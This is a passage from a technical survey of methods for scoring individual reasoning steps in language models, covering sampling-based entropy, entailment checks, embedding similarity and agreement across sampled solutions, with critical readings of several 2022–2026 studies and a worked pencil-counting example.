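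Manchingal and colleagues score whole answers because some errors appear only when the parts are combined. For example, a trip can exceed its budget even if each day is affordable on its own. They argue that scoring individual steps cannot, by construction, detect such errors. That is true if the score is computed from one step in isolation, but a score computed from the whole prefix could detect that the third hotel takes the total over budget.

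On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trips with budgets and other requirements, the method chose among plans from four language models. These are the average violation scores of the chosen plans (lower is better).

| How the plan was chosen | Average violation |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.231 |
| Learned quality alone | 0.058 |
| Constraint penalties alone | 0.038 |
| Both | 0.046 |

The penalties alone did best, as expected when the test measures violations of similar constraints. Manchingal and colleagues defend the learned term by arguing that it covers aspects of quality the rules leave out. The result for the learned term alone is more relevant when no verifier exists, because the penalties are already a partial verifier.

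On tasks without penalties, the score consisted only of the learned term. It selected correct answers to 67.7% of the problems in MuSR, a set of long stories that require inference, compared with 56.3% for random choice and 64.4% for a majority vote. On GSM8K it was slightly less accurate than the majority vote, at 97.0% against 97.3%. When the scorer trained on GSM8K was applied to the harder MATH-500 problems, it chose correct answers less often than random selection (65.6% against 68.4%). Manchingal and colleagues attribute this to the scorer having learned to recognize the format of good answers instead of the quality of their reasoning.

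The method measures uncertainty separately, by how much the five scoring models disagree. On TravelPlanner, declining to answer the 40% of problems with the most disagreement raised the share of plans without violations from 28.0% to 36.7%. On MuSR, the AUROC of disagreement was 0.44, so the scoring models disagreed slightly less about wrong answers than right ones.

Some learned energies apply to hidden reasoning instead of text. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that reasons through a series of internal states and is designed to lower a learned energy as it does so. On arithmetic problems, the correlation between the final energy and the size of the error was only 0.073, so energy accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in error.

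## Scores from sampling alternative continuations

Another way to score a step is to rerun the model from some point in the trace and measure how much the new text varies.

Two procedures score a step by sampling alternative continuations. One samples several versions of the next step and computes their semantic entropy, which measures how much what the model writes next varies. The other samples several completions of the whole trace and computes the entropy of their final answers. This answer entropy measures how uncertain the final answer still is.

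### Semantic entropy of the next step

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) defines semantic entropy for complete answers to a question. To apply it to a step, one samples from a prefix instead:

1. Sample $m$ versions of the next step at a temperature above zero (the temperature sets how random the sampling is), and cut them all by the same rule.
2. Take the versions one at a time. If a version and a member of an existing group entail each other, add the version to that group. Otherwise, start a new group.
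3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where $p(c)$ is the share of versions in group $c$:

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c).$$

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes this way of grouping. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) groups two texts together if an entailment model gives a probability of entailment above 0.5 in both directions.

Here are five invented versions of the step that follows "The school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and hands out 58".

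| Sampled next step | Group |
|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 408. | A |
| 24 times 17 gives 408. | A |
| So it started with 408 pencils. | A |
| 17 × 24 = 418. | B |
| It gets 25 of the 58 back, so it is down 33. | C |

The shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 0.95. The third version belongs in group A only if the entailment model is also given the prefix, because "it started with 408 pencils" does not mention the boxes. Without the prefix, that version would form its own group and the entropy would be 1.33.

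Semantic entropy at this point depends only on the prefix, so it is the same whether the trace continues with 408 or 418. The share of samples in the same group as the written step does differ, at 0.6 for 408 and 0.2 for 418.

Group C raises the entropy even though it is another valid way to reach the answer. Semantic entropy therefore does not distinguish doubt about a result from a free choice of method. It can also be zero before a difficult calculation if every sample begins with the same plan.

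The original version of the score requires token probabilities because it gives each group the total probability of its samples instead of their share of the count. *Semantic Uncertainty* then estimates the entropy by averaging $-\log p(c)$ over groups $c$ drawn from the model. This average needs one term per sample, not one per distinct group. With shares of 0.8 and 0.2, averaging over samples gives the correct entropy of 0.50, while averaging over distinct groups gives 0.92.

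### Answer entropy after each prefix

Answer entropy requires longer samples but usually no entailment model:

1. Cut the trace after each step to get a series of prefixes.
2. From each prefix, sample $m$ completions that continue to a final answer.
3. Extract the answers, treat equivalent forms such as 26 and 26.00 as the same, and compute $H_k$, the entropy of their shares $p_k(a)$ after step $k$, with the same formula as above.

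If the model finishes each of the five versions above without further mistakes, four of them end in 375 and the one with 418 ends in 385. The answer entropy is 0.50, lower than the semantic entropy, because differences in method no longer affect it.

To see how answer entropy changes over a trace, suppose a model writes the four pencil steps from the opening section, including the wrong product and the mistaken addition that cancels it. The table uses invented data to show five answers sampled after each step.

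| After the step | Five sampled answers | Shares | Answer entropy | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion to 34 dozen | 375, 375, 375, 325, 350 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| Product: 418 (wrong) | 385, 385, 385, 385, 375 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| Subtraction: 360 | 385, 385, 385, 375, 375 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| Addition: 375 (invalid) | 375, 375, 375, 375, 375 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

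Entropy rises only at the subtraction, which is locally valid. It falls at both invalid steps, because most completions give the answer 385 after the wrong product and all of them give 375 after the mistaken addition. A rule that flags rises in entropy would therefore flag the subtraction and miss both invalid steps.

The last column estimates the success probability, which is possible here only because the right answer is known.

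Completing a long trace from every prefix takes far more tokens than resampling each step. For a trace of $T$ steps with $L$ tokens each, sampling $m$ versions of every step takes about $mTL$ tokens. Completing the trace $m$ times from every prefix takes about $mLT(T-1)/2$, because early prefixes leave most of the trace still to write. For an 800-token trace of 20 steps, with five samples, resampling takes 4,000 tokens and completing every prefix takes 38,000. With five samples, semantic entropy also needs up to 20 entailment comparisons per step. For the 469-step AIME traces that Belkhiter and colleagues counted, completing every prefix five times would take more than a thousand times as many tokens as the trace itself.

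Asking the model for its answer immediately after the prefix, as *Think or Not?* does, takes less compute. But it measures the answer the model would give now, which can differ greatly from the one it would reach by reasoning further. Min and colleagues tested a method that stops the reasoning once consecutive early answers agree. This cut a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 81.7% to 23.2%, so agreement between early answers was evidently a poor sign that the model had reached the right answer.

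### What five samples can resolve

Five sampled answers can split in only seven ways, so the entropy can only be 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 or 1.61. An entropy of zero is also weak evidence that the model is certain, because a model that gives one answer 80% of the time will give it in all five samples about a third of the time.

In *When Models Hesitate*, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) took five samples for each of 130 prompts from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Entropy across the samples identified wrong majority answers with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.80. They observe that the most informative distinction is between full agreement and any disagreement, so finer differences in entropy may add little.

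They also found that semantic entropy did no better than plain answer entropy. This result is weak evidence about whether grouping by meaning helps, because their version grouped answers by exact match after normalising them. They acknowledge that this makes the two scores functionally equivalent on such tasks.

Small samples are a bigger problem when the score is a change from one prefix to the next. Suppose two answers have true shares of 0.8 and 0.2 at two successive prefixes. With five samples at each prefix, the measured entropy rises 33% of the time even though the true entropy is unchanged. Over four such prefixes, the chance of at least one rise is 80%. If the true shares are 0.98 and 0.02, that chance falls to 25%. A trace may therefore have no rises because its entropy was low throughout, not because each step reduced the uncertainty.

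### Zhao's study of entropy trajectories

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) tested whether the way answer entropy changes from step to step predicts a correct final answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one trace for each of 300 GSM8K problems at a temperature of 0.1. A program split the traces at labels such as "Step 1:", and the model wrote five completions from each prefix at a temperature of 0.7.

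Zhao calls a trace monotone if its entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next. The definition allows the entropy to stay level, so a trace whose samples agree on one wrong answer at every step is also monotone.

Of the 300 traces, 221 were monotone, and 68.8% of these had correct answers, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The difference is 21.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 34.3). Zhao writes that 42 non-monotone traces had correct answers, but 46.8% of 79 is 37, and 42 is the number with wrong answers.

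The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness (rank correlation −0.06). One likely reason is that an easy problem can start with all five samples in agreement, so entropy cannot fall. Zhao suggests another reason, which is that some traces converge quickly on a wrong answer.

The same pattern appeared in other runs.

| Run | Problems | Monotone traces | Accuracy, monotone | Accuracy, other |
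|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 73.7% | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K sample | 300 | 39.7% | 72.3% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all of GSM8K | 1,319 | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% |

On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 63.7% for traces with no rises to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more. The relationship is strong, but harder problems may cause both more rises and more mistakes.

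The gap on GSM8K is probably smaller than the headline result. When Zhao repeated the 300-problem run with three other random seeds, the gaps were 5.2, 8.3 and 13.8 points, an average of 9.1. The original run's overall accuracy was also unusually low, at 63%, whereas the full GSM8K run implies about 90% for the same model. A random sample of 300 problems would almost never differ that much by chance, so the two runs must have differed in some other way.

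Varying the tolerance is a weak robustness check. The gap stayed at 21.9 points for every tolerance up to 0.10, but it could hardly have changed, because with five usable answers the closest two possible entropies are 0.105 apart. Varying the number of samples per prefix is a better test. With three, five and ten samples, the gap was 22.5, 21.9 and 21.2 points, while the share of monotone traces fell from 84% to 70%.

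The length limit on completions may also have affected the entropies. Each completion could have at most 150 tokens, but the original traces averaged 235. A completion from an early prefix could therefore end before reaching the answer, and the program would then take the last suitable number in the text instead. In that case, some of the early entropy would be disagreement between intermediate results.

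Zhao compared monotonicity with lower-compute methods for deciding which answers to trust. The risk-coverage measure below averages the error rate as the method accepts more answers, so lower is better.

| How answers are ranked | Accuracy of the most trusted 73.7% | Risk-coverage measure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.9% | 0.398 |
| Shortest trace first | 65.6% | 0.310 |
| Lowest final entropy first | 65.2% | 0.313 |
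| Monotone traces first | 68.8% | 0.311 |

Counting steps does equally well on the risk-coverage measure and requires no extra samples. Monotonicity is more accurate in the middle column, but 73.7% is exactly the share of monotone traces, which is where a yes-or-no score does best. Monotonicity still had a partial correlation of 0.18 with correctness after Zhao controlled for the number of steps, so it measures more than length.

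Voting over complete traces was better still. With three independent traces per problem and answers ranked by how many traces agreed, the top 73.7% of answers were 70.6% accurate. Voting used 831 tokens per problem, compared with an estimated 1,500 for monotonicity. Zhao therefore presents monotonicity as an interpretable signal that takes little compute and can sort traces, not as a replacement for voting. Monotonicity's remaining advantage is that it gives a value for each step, but the study had no step labels to test those values against.

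Zhao also reports that confidence based on token log-probabilities becomes less well calibrated deeper into the trace, with calibration error rising from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. This error is measured against whether the final answer is correct, not whether the step is.

This rise probably reflects the lower accuracy of long traces more than any property of late steps. Zhao turned a step's mean log-probability $\bar\ell$ into a confidence with the formula $1/(1+e^{-(\bar\ell+1.5)})$, which cannot exceed 0.818, and the confidences stayed close to that limit. The calibration error is therefore roughly 0.81 minus the accuracy. At the first step this is 0.81 − 0.63 = 0.18, close to the reported value. At the eighth step, only traces with at least eight steps remain, and an error of 0.312 implies that about half of them had correct answers. The number of such traces is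 unclear, since one table gives 42 and another 25.

### When a fall in entropy means progress

Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, examine why falling answer entropy should have anything to do with correctness. They define two quantities for step $k$. One is the fall in entropy, $\delta_k = H_{k-1} - H_k$. The other is the gain for the correct answer $a^*$,

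$$\Delta_k = \log\frac{p_k(a^*)}{p_{k-1}(a^*)}.$$

They prove that a fall in entropy does not imply a gain for the correct answer, even on average. For example, the wrong product in the pencils table lowers entropy by 0.45 but also lowers the share of correct answers from 0.6 to 0.2, so $\Delta$ is −1.10.

The assumption in their title is that $\Delta$ is positive on average over the steps where entropy falls. In the pencils trace, those steps are the product (−1.10) and the addition (+0.92), which average −0.09. One such trace does not refute the assumption, which concerns an average over many questions. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explicitly make a similar assumption in *Rethinking Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Training*, that lower semantic entropy makes a correct answer more likely. In their experiment with repeated rounds of reasoning, entropy fell on some questions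 but rose or stayed level on others.

Testing the assumption directly would take too much computation, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured a correlation instead. For each trace, they sampled 16 completions at evenly spaced points and correlated the answer entropy with the surprisal of the correct answer. A positive correlation means the correct answer tends to become more likely as entropy falls.

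| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, before instruction tuning | −0.53 | −0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B, after | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled-7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning usually raised the correlation. In a more controlled test, Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Gemma model on worked GSM8K solutions, and its correlation rose from negative to positive during training. So what a fall in entropy indicates depends on the model's training.

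They attribute the low values on MATH to problems beyond the models' abilities. For the DeepSeek model, the length limit could be another cause. Generations stopped at 600 tokens, while this model averaged 8,500 tokens per trace in the ETR experiments, which used a different mix of problems. Completions without a readable answer all counted as the same "null" answer. If more completions hit the limit before answering from one point to the next, the entropy would fall while the correct answer became rarer, which would appear as a negative correlation.

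A positive correlation for a whole trace does not mean that every fall in entropy is progress. The pencils trace has a correlation of 0.36, but its first fall comes from the wrong product.

### Forking-paths analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, look for the exact token at which the outcome changes. At each position in a trace, they take up to ten of the model's most likely tokens, each with a probability of at least 5%, and sample 30 completions continuing from each one. They then weight the resulting answers by the model's probabilities to get an answer distribution $o_t$ for every position $t$.

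They then measure how far $o_t$ is from the distribution at the start and use a statistical model to find sudden changes. They test this with GPT-3.5 on 30 prompts from each of seven tasks. The share of traces with at least one clear change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names, and was 27% on GSM8K.

In one trace, GPT-3.5 has to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, is the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the model writes "Mia" and nearly all the probability shifts to Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. Confidence in the final answer is about 40% at the first token and close to 100% at the last. Answer entropy therefore falls sharply at the error, as it does at the wrong product in the pencils trace, so Zhao's rule would not flag this step.

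A change in the distribution itself is easier to detect. In the pencils table, the distance between the answer shares before and after a step (the square root of the summed squared differences) is 0.94 for the product, 0.28 for the subtraction and 0.85 for the addition. Both invalid steps have large distances, but so would a correct step that settles the question, so a large distance shows only that the step had a large effect on the answers.

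Some changes occur at tokens that seem unimportant. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis. A threshold on the distance would flag such a step even if it contained no claim to check.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimate how easily a different token could have changed a trace's answer. They define the hazard $h(t)$ as the total probability of alternative tokens at position $t$ that would greatly change the answer distribution. The probability of sampling no such token in the whole trace should be the product of $1-h(t)$ over all positions. (Their paper prints one minus the product of the hazards, which would increase along the trace, but their plotted curves decrease.) This probability averaged between 0.13 and 0.33 across the seven tasks, so a single trace is often a poor guide to what the model would answer on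 another attempt.

The analysis takes about a million tokens per trace. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the answer distribution from hidden states instead. They trained linear models on Llama-3.2-3B's hidden states from ten algebra problems. The prediction error, measured as a divergence between distributions, was 0.11. It was 0.19 when they used another model's hidden states for the same text, and 0.85 when they always predicted the most common answer. So the hidden states seem to contain information about the outcome beyond what is in the text. But the test used held-out token positions rather than new problems, and neighbouring positions often have similar distributions. Training the predictor also requires the samples it is meant to replace.

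### Errors repeated in every sample

Answer entropy shares the weakness that Semantic Energy was meant to repair, because it is zero when a model makes the same mistake in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such errors in short factual answers. They took 15 samples per question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's most likely answer.

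For four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied between samples. For self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, it was 0.36 to 0.54. Values below 0.5 make sense because correct answers sometimes vary a little and these errors do not. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If this trend continues, sampling will be unable to detect a growing share of the remaining errors.

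*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* suggests also recording the probability of the sampled text, since a model might repeat a wrong answer while giving it low probability. Tan and colleagues' results offer limited support for this, because the answer's probability had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent errors, often close to chance.

A second model helps more. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions. Adding the second model's hidden states to a trained error detector improved its AUROC on these errors for every model tested. But different models' mistakes are still correlated. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

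They also tested how much agreement on wrong answers would arise if samples were independent draws from each question's typical mix of answers, estimating the mix from other runs and simulating the votes. For five open-weight models, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it reproduced 81 to 93% on GPQA and 59 to 78% on AIME. A popular wrong answer is therefore enough to explain most of the false consensus, and drawing more samples would only confirm its popularity. Agreement is still useful evidence of correctness, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85, but it is far from proof.

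### The argument that these scores only cluster outputs

In *Position*, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue that most methods for measuring uncertainty in language models are unsupervised clustering and therefore cannot protect against confident mistakes. They exclude token-level entropy, groups of separately trained models, and classifiers trained on correct and incorrect answers from this claim.

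By definition, semantic entropy and answer entropy both sort samples into groups and measure how concentrated the samples are in those groups. Chen and colleagues extend this point to graph-based scores, which link samples by similarity and estimate the number of groups from the eigenvalues of a matrix. If similarity is 1 within groups and 0 between them, five samples that split 4–1 and five that split 3–2 both get a score of 2.

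Chen and colleagues also include methods that ask a model whether its own answer is true. Their evidence is a plot in which the model's hidden states form separate regions for high and low confidence. This is the weakest part of their argument. Hidden states that lead to different outputs must differ somehow, and a classifier trained on correctness could produce a similar plot, yet they exempt trained classifiers.

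The next premise, that concentration does not guarantee correctness, is clearly right, just as a model can be certain and still be wrong. Its practical importance depends on how often models are consistently wrong, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that this happens often enough to matter.

Chen and colleagues add that the scores depend on arbitrary settings. At a temperature of zero, for example, all samples are the same, so the entropy is zero. They also show that different methods rank different questions as most uncertain. The 10% of questions with the highest semantic entropy and the 10% with the lowest self-rated confidence had an overlap of 0.08 (shared questions divided by all questions in either set). Two random selections would have an overlap of about 0.05. The low overlap shows that the choice of method matters, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that the methods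 are "philosophically identical".

Chen and colleagues discuss one reply, that uncertainty scores are supposed to measure a model's belief and not the truth. This defends the scores as measures of model certainty, but the objection still holds for anyone who wants to use them to find errors. The better reply is that agreement is a good enough proxy for correctness in practice, because wrong answers usually vary more than right ones. Chen and colleagues respond that high average AUROCs come mostly from easy cases and hide the confident mistakes.

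Both sides of this exchange are partly right. Even if the method is "just" clustering, it can provide real information about correctness, as the AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors show. But agreement among samples is a much weaker reason to trust a step than disagreement is to check it.

The argument also concerns samples taken at a single point, whereas sampling from many prefixes can show where the answers change. In the Mia Sara trace, samples taken near the end all agree, but comparing the distributions before and after the 34th token shows where the model switched away from the correct answer. The comparison cannot show that the change was for the worse, but it narrows down which step a person or a judge model should check.

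## Judging a step by its meaning: entailment, agreement and self-assessment

Some methods score a step by its meaning rather than by the probability of its tokens. They compare the step with earlier text or with steps from other solutions, or they prompt a model to judge whether the step is correct. None of these methods verifies the step directly, as redoing a multiplication would, so each score indicates correctness only if an assumption holds.

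| Score | What it measures | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | How strongly the earlier text supports the step | The earlier text is true and complete, and the entailment model can follow the inference |
| Similarity | How close the step's embedding is to that of the question or another step | Wrong steps lie further away than right ones |
| Agreement | How often other samples contain a matching step | Right steps recur more often than wrong ones |
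| Self-assessment | How likely the model thinks it is that the step is right | The model can recognise mistakes that it was able to make |

### Entailment by earlier steps

*ReCEval* (2023), a set of scores for reasoning traces, applies an entailment model within a single step. It separates the step into premises and a conclusion, then scores the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A conclusion that the premises neither support nor contradict also scores low, which penalises invented facts.

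An entailment check also penalises ordinary shorthand. The first step of the pencils trace concludes that 17 boxes hold 34 dozen pencils because 24 is two dozen, without stating that each box holds 24. *ReCEval* therefore adds a second measure for informal steps, based on how much the premises help a model predict the conclusion.

The entailment model can also take the question and all earlier steps as its premise. This supplies most of what a step leaves out, but it also includes any earlier mistakes. For example, "418 − 58 = 360, so 360 pencils remain" follows from the mistaken earlier claim that there are 418 pencils, so it correctly scores high for local validity even though its conclusion is false.

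You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, restrict which claims can serve as premises. Their method, ARES, goes through the trace in order and keeps each claim with a probability equal to how strongly the premises kept so far entail it. If $\Pr(A)$ is the probability of having kept exactly the set $A$ of earlier claims, and $\mathcal{E}(A, c_k)$ is the probability that this set entails claim $c_k$, then the claim's score is

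$$\tau_k = \sum_A \Pr(A)\,\mathcal{E}(A, c_k).$$

The number of possible sets doubles with every claim, so the program samples sets instead of summing over all of them.

Suppose the entailment model gives the wrong product, 418, a probability of 0.1. ARES then keeps 418 as a premise in a tenth of the samples. If the subtraction's entailment probability is 1 with 418 among the premises and 0 without it, the subtraction's score is 0.1 instead of 1.

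On four datasets, You et al. compared the two approaches and a judge model that labels all the steps at once. The values are F1 scores averaged over right and wrong steps, and GPT-4o-mini did the judging.

| Dataset | All earlier claims as premises | ARES | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of invented rules | 0.49 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Recipes | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| PRMBench | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
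| DeltaBench | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

The large gains are on the first two datasets, which You and colleagues built for this purpose by removing a rule or an ingredient so that a step and everything after it lacked support. On the other two, ARES scores close to plain entailment. You and colleagues explain that naturally occurring traces contain fewer carried-over errors and that annotators don't always mark them.

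ARES also depends heavily on the entailment model. Its F1 on DeltaBench fell to 0.50 with Qwen3-4B in that role, because the smaller model often accepted whatever claim came next.

The "guarantees" in the paper's title cover only sampling error. For a trace of ten claims, 265 samples per claim are enough to bring every estimated score within 0.1 of its exact value with 90% probability. But the exact value still depends on the entailment model's output. If the model wrongly classifies 34 × 12 = 418 as entailed, more samples will make the estimated score more precise but won't correct the error.

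### Similarity between embeddings

An early set of scores for reasoning steps relied mainly on embeddings. Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, compare each step with the sentence of the question that it most resembles. If $h_i$ is the embedding of step $i$ and $s_j$ that of sentence $j$, the step's alignment is

$$\mathrm{align}(h_i) = \frac{1 + \max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}.$$

A low value is supposed to indicate that a step contains a misreading of the question or something irrelevant. Other ROSCOE scores measure repetition, as the highest similarity between any two steps, and inconsistency, as the highest probability that any two steps contradict each other.

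ROSCOE detects some of these faults well. On one dataset, its repetition scores separated every trace with a duplicated step from every trace without one. Its results on real errors are weaker. On GSM8K solutions with human labels, Golovneva and colleagues report a Somers' D of 0.64 for the best similarity score and 0.35 for the best contradiction score. Somers' D is a rank correlation that equals twice the AUROC minus 1 when the label is yes or no, so these values correspond to AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.67. Both are the highest values across several scores and error types, and both apply to whole traces.

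The scores also shift between datasets, so a threshold that detects repetition in one would flag almost every trace in another, including unaltered ones. Liu and colleagues adapted two ROSCOE scores to single steps on MoreHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and got AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.52.

Embedding similarity is a poor check of whether two statements mean the same thing. *Retrieved but not ranked* (Rashid and Kellis, 2026) compares a competition problem with two variants. The variant with one flipped inequality, which is a different problem, had a cosine similarity of 0.860 to the original, higher than the 0.821 for a mathematically identical variant with renamed variables. Over 500 heavily disguised problems, neither of two embedding models ever ranked the true equivalent first. The benchmark deliberately includes such misleading variants, so the failure rate would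 be lower on ordinary text.

Negation is no easier to detect. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differ by two unimportant words have a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raises the similarity to 0.98.

In mathematics, numbers are the main problem for comparing steps by their embeddings. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could match texts by their numerical details. Their average accuracy was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and they did no better than guessing on four-digit integers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity of two numbers depended more on how they look than on their values. The steps "17 × 24 = 408" and "17 × 24 = 418" should therefore have nearly the same embedding.

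Similarity checks can also flag valid steps. *E-Gen* (2025) flags a step in a derivation when its similarity to the previous step falls below a threshold set on correct derivations. The method wrongly flagged some steps that were mathematically equivalent to the previous one but looked very different.

Knowing the answer doesn't help much either. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) compared, after each step, a model's representation of the text so far with its representation of the correct answer. Their similarity generally rose as the reasoning went on, but it hardly separated correct traces from incorrect ones.

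### Agreement with new samples of the same step

A step can instead be trusted more when other samples make the same claim. *Don't Overthink It* (2026) uses agreement to decide how much computation an agent should spend on each action. It explicitly assumes that high agreement among sampled actions reliably predicts that the step is correct, but tests this only indirectly, through task success. Steps with agreement of at least 0.75 belonged to eventually successful tasks more often than steps with agreement below 0.5. This pattern would also appear if easy tasks had both higher agreement and more success, even if agreement couldn't distinguish right steps from wrong ones within a task.

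*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement by sampling ten continuations from the prefix of each step. A judge model decides whether each continuation is consistent with the step the model originally wrote, and the step's score is the share that are consistent. To limit computation, at most 20 steps are sampled per trace. Because every continuation starts from the same prefix, a step that follows validly from a false premise should score well, as it does with plain entailment.

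Average agreement was only slightly lower on much harder problems. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model answered 63% of AIME problems correctly, with an average agreement of 0.73. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it answered 6% correctly, with an average agreement of 0.65. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since a trace can contain many correct steps and still reach a wrong answer, but an agreement of 0.65 would be a poor reason to trust a trace.

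### Stepwise Confidence Attribution

Liu and colleagues compare steps across complete solutions. Their method, Stepwise Confidence Attribution, first samples 20 traces per problem at a temperature of 1.0. They prompt the model to give each step a description, a result and a list of the earlier steps it uses. The method then keeps the traces whose final answers are known to be correct and uses them as references.

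If $\mathcal{S}^+$ is the set of reference traces, the confidence in step $t$ is

$$c(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}^+|}\sum_{S \in \mathcal{S}^+} \operatorname{Agg}_{t' \in S}\ \mathrm{sim}(t, t').$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is either the cosine between two embeddings or the probability of entailment, and $\operatorname{Agg}$ is either the maximum or the mean over the steps of one reference trace. For example, if $\operatorname{Agg}$ is the maximum and a step's best matches in four references score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, its confidence is their mean, 0.675.

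The graph version also considers how steps depend on one another. Each trace becomes a graph whose nodes are intermediate results and whose edges are the operations that produce them. A search looks for the largest part that the graph shares with each reference graph, counting two steps as a match only if an entailment model gives at least 0.7 for both the operation and the result. The share of references in which a step belongs to the common part, $m$, becomes a training target. A small neural network learns to predict $m$ by minimising

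$$H(p) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(p, m),$$

where $p$ is the network's prediction for each step. The entropy $H(p)$ pushes predictions towards 0 or 1, and the cross-entropy $\mathrm{CE}$ pulls them towards the target.

Once trained, the network estimates agreement for a new trace without any references. With Phi-4-reasoning on GSM8K, it had an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.77 for the explicit graph search, and took about three minutes instead of 19 hours. On the Math competition problems, the explicit search was better, at 0.73 against 0.69.

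These are the AUROCs for separating wrong steps from right ones. "Entailment agreement" uses the maximum over each reference trace, and P(True) is the probability the model itself assigns to the step being correct.

| Model and dataset | P(True) | Token entropy | Entailment agreement | Graph version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, GSM8K | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
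| Phi-4-reasoning, GSM8K | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MoreHopQA | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, MoreHopQA | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, MoreHopQA | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Math | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Math | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, Math | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

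The graph version is best in seven of the nine rows. On GSM8K, both kinds of agreement are far better than entropy. On Math, entailment agreement is barely above chance for two of the three models, and the graph version is only modestly better.

Agreement by best cosine match, which is not in the table, had an AUROC below 0.5 in eight of the nine settings. This is consistent with the difficulty of distinguishing numbers by their embeddings. A wrong step that differs from a right one by a digit will still have a very close match in a correct solution.

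### What the answer key contributes

GPT-4o labeled each step 1 or 0, given the problem, the correct answer and the whole trace. Its instructions were to check the step's description and value, and whether the step follows from the problem or earlier steps. These criteria mix truth with local validity, so the subtraction in the pencils trace could receive either label.

The main method and the labels thus both use the known answer, and some of the measured agreement between them may come from that. The published procedure also compares each trace with all the correct traces without excluding the trace itself, so a step in a correct trace would always have one perfect match. If only two of the 20 traces are correct, that match alone contributes 0.5 to the step's score.

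In a more reassuring test, Liu and colleagues took 50 MoreHopQA traces with wrong answers from each of two models and identified the wrong step in each by hand. The step with the lowest graph score was the wrong one in 60% of the traces for Phi-4 and 80% for DeepSeek. Because every trace had a wrong answer, the score could not have identified the step just by detecting that the answer was wrong.

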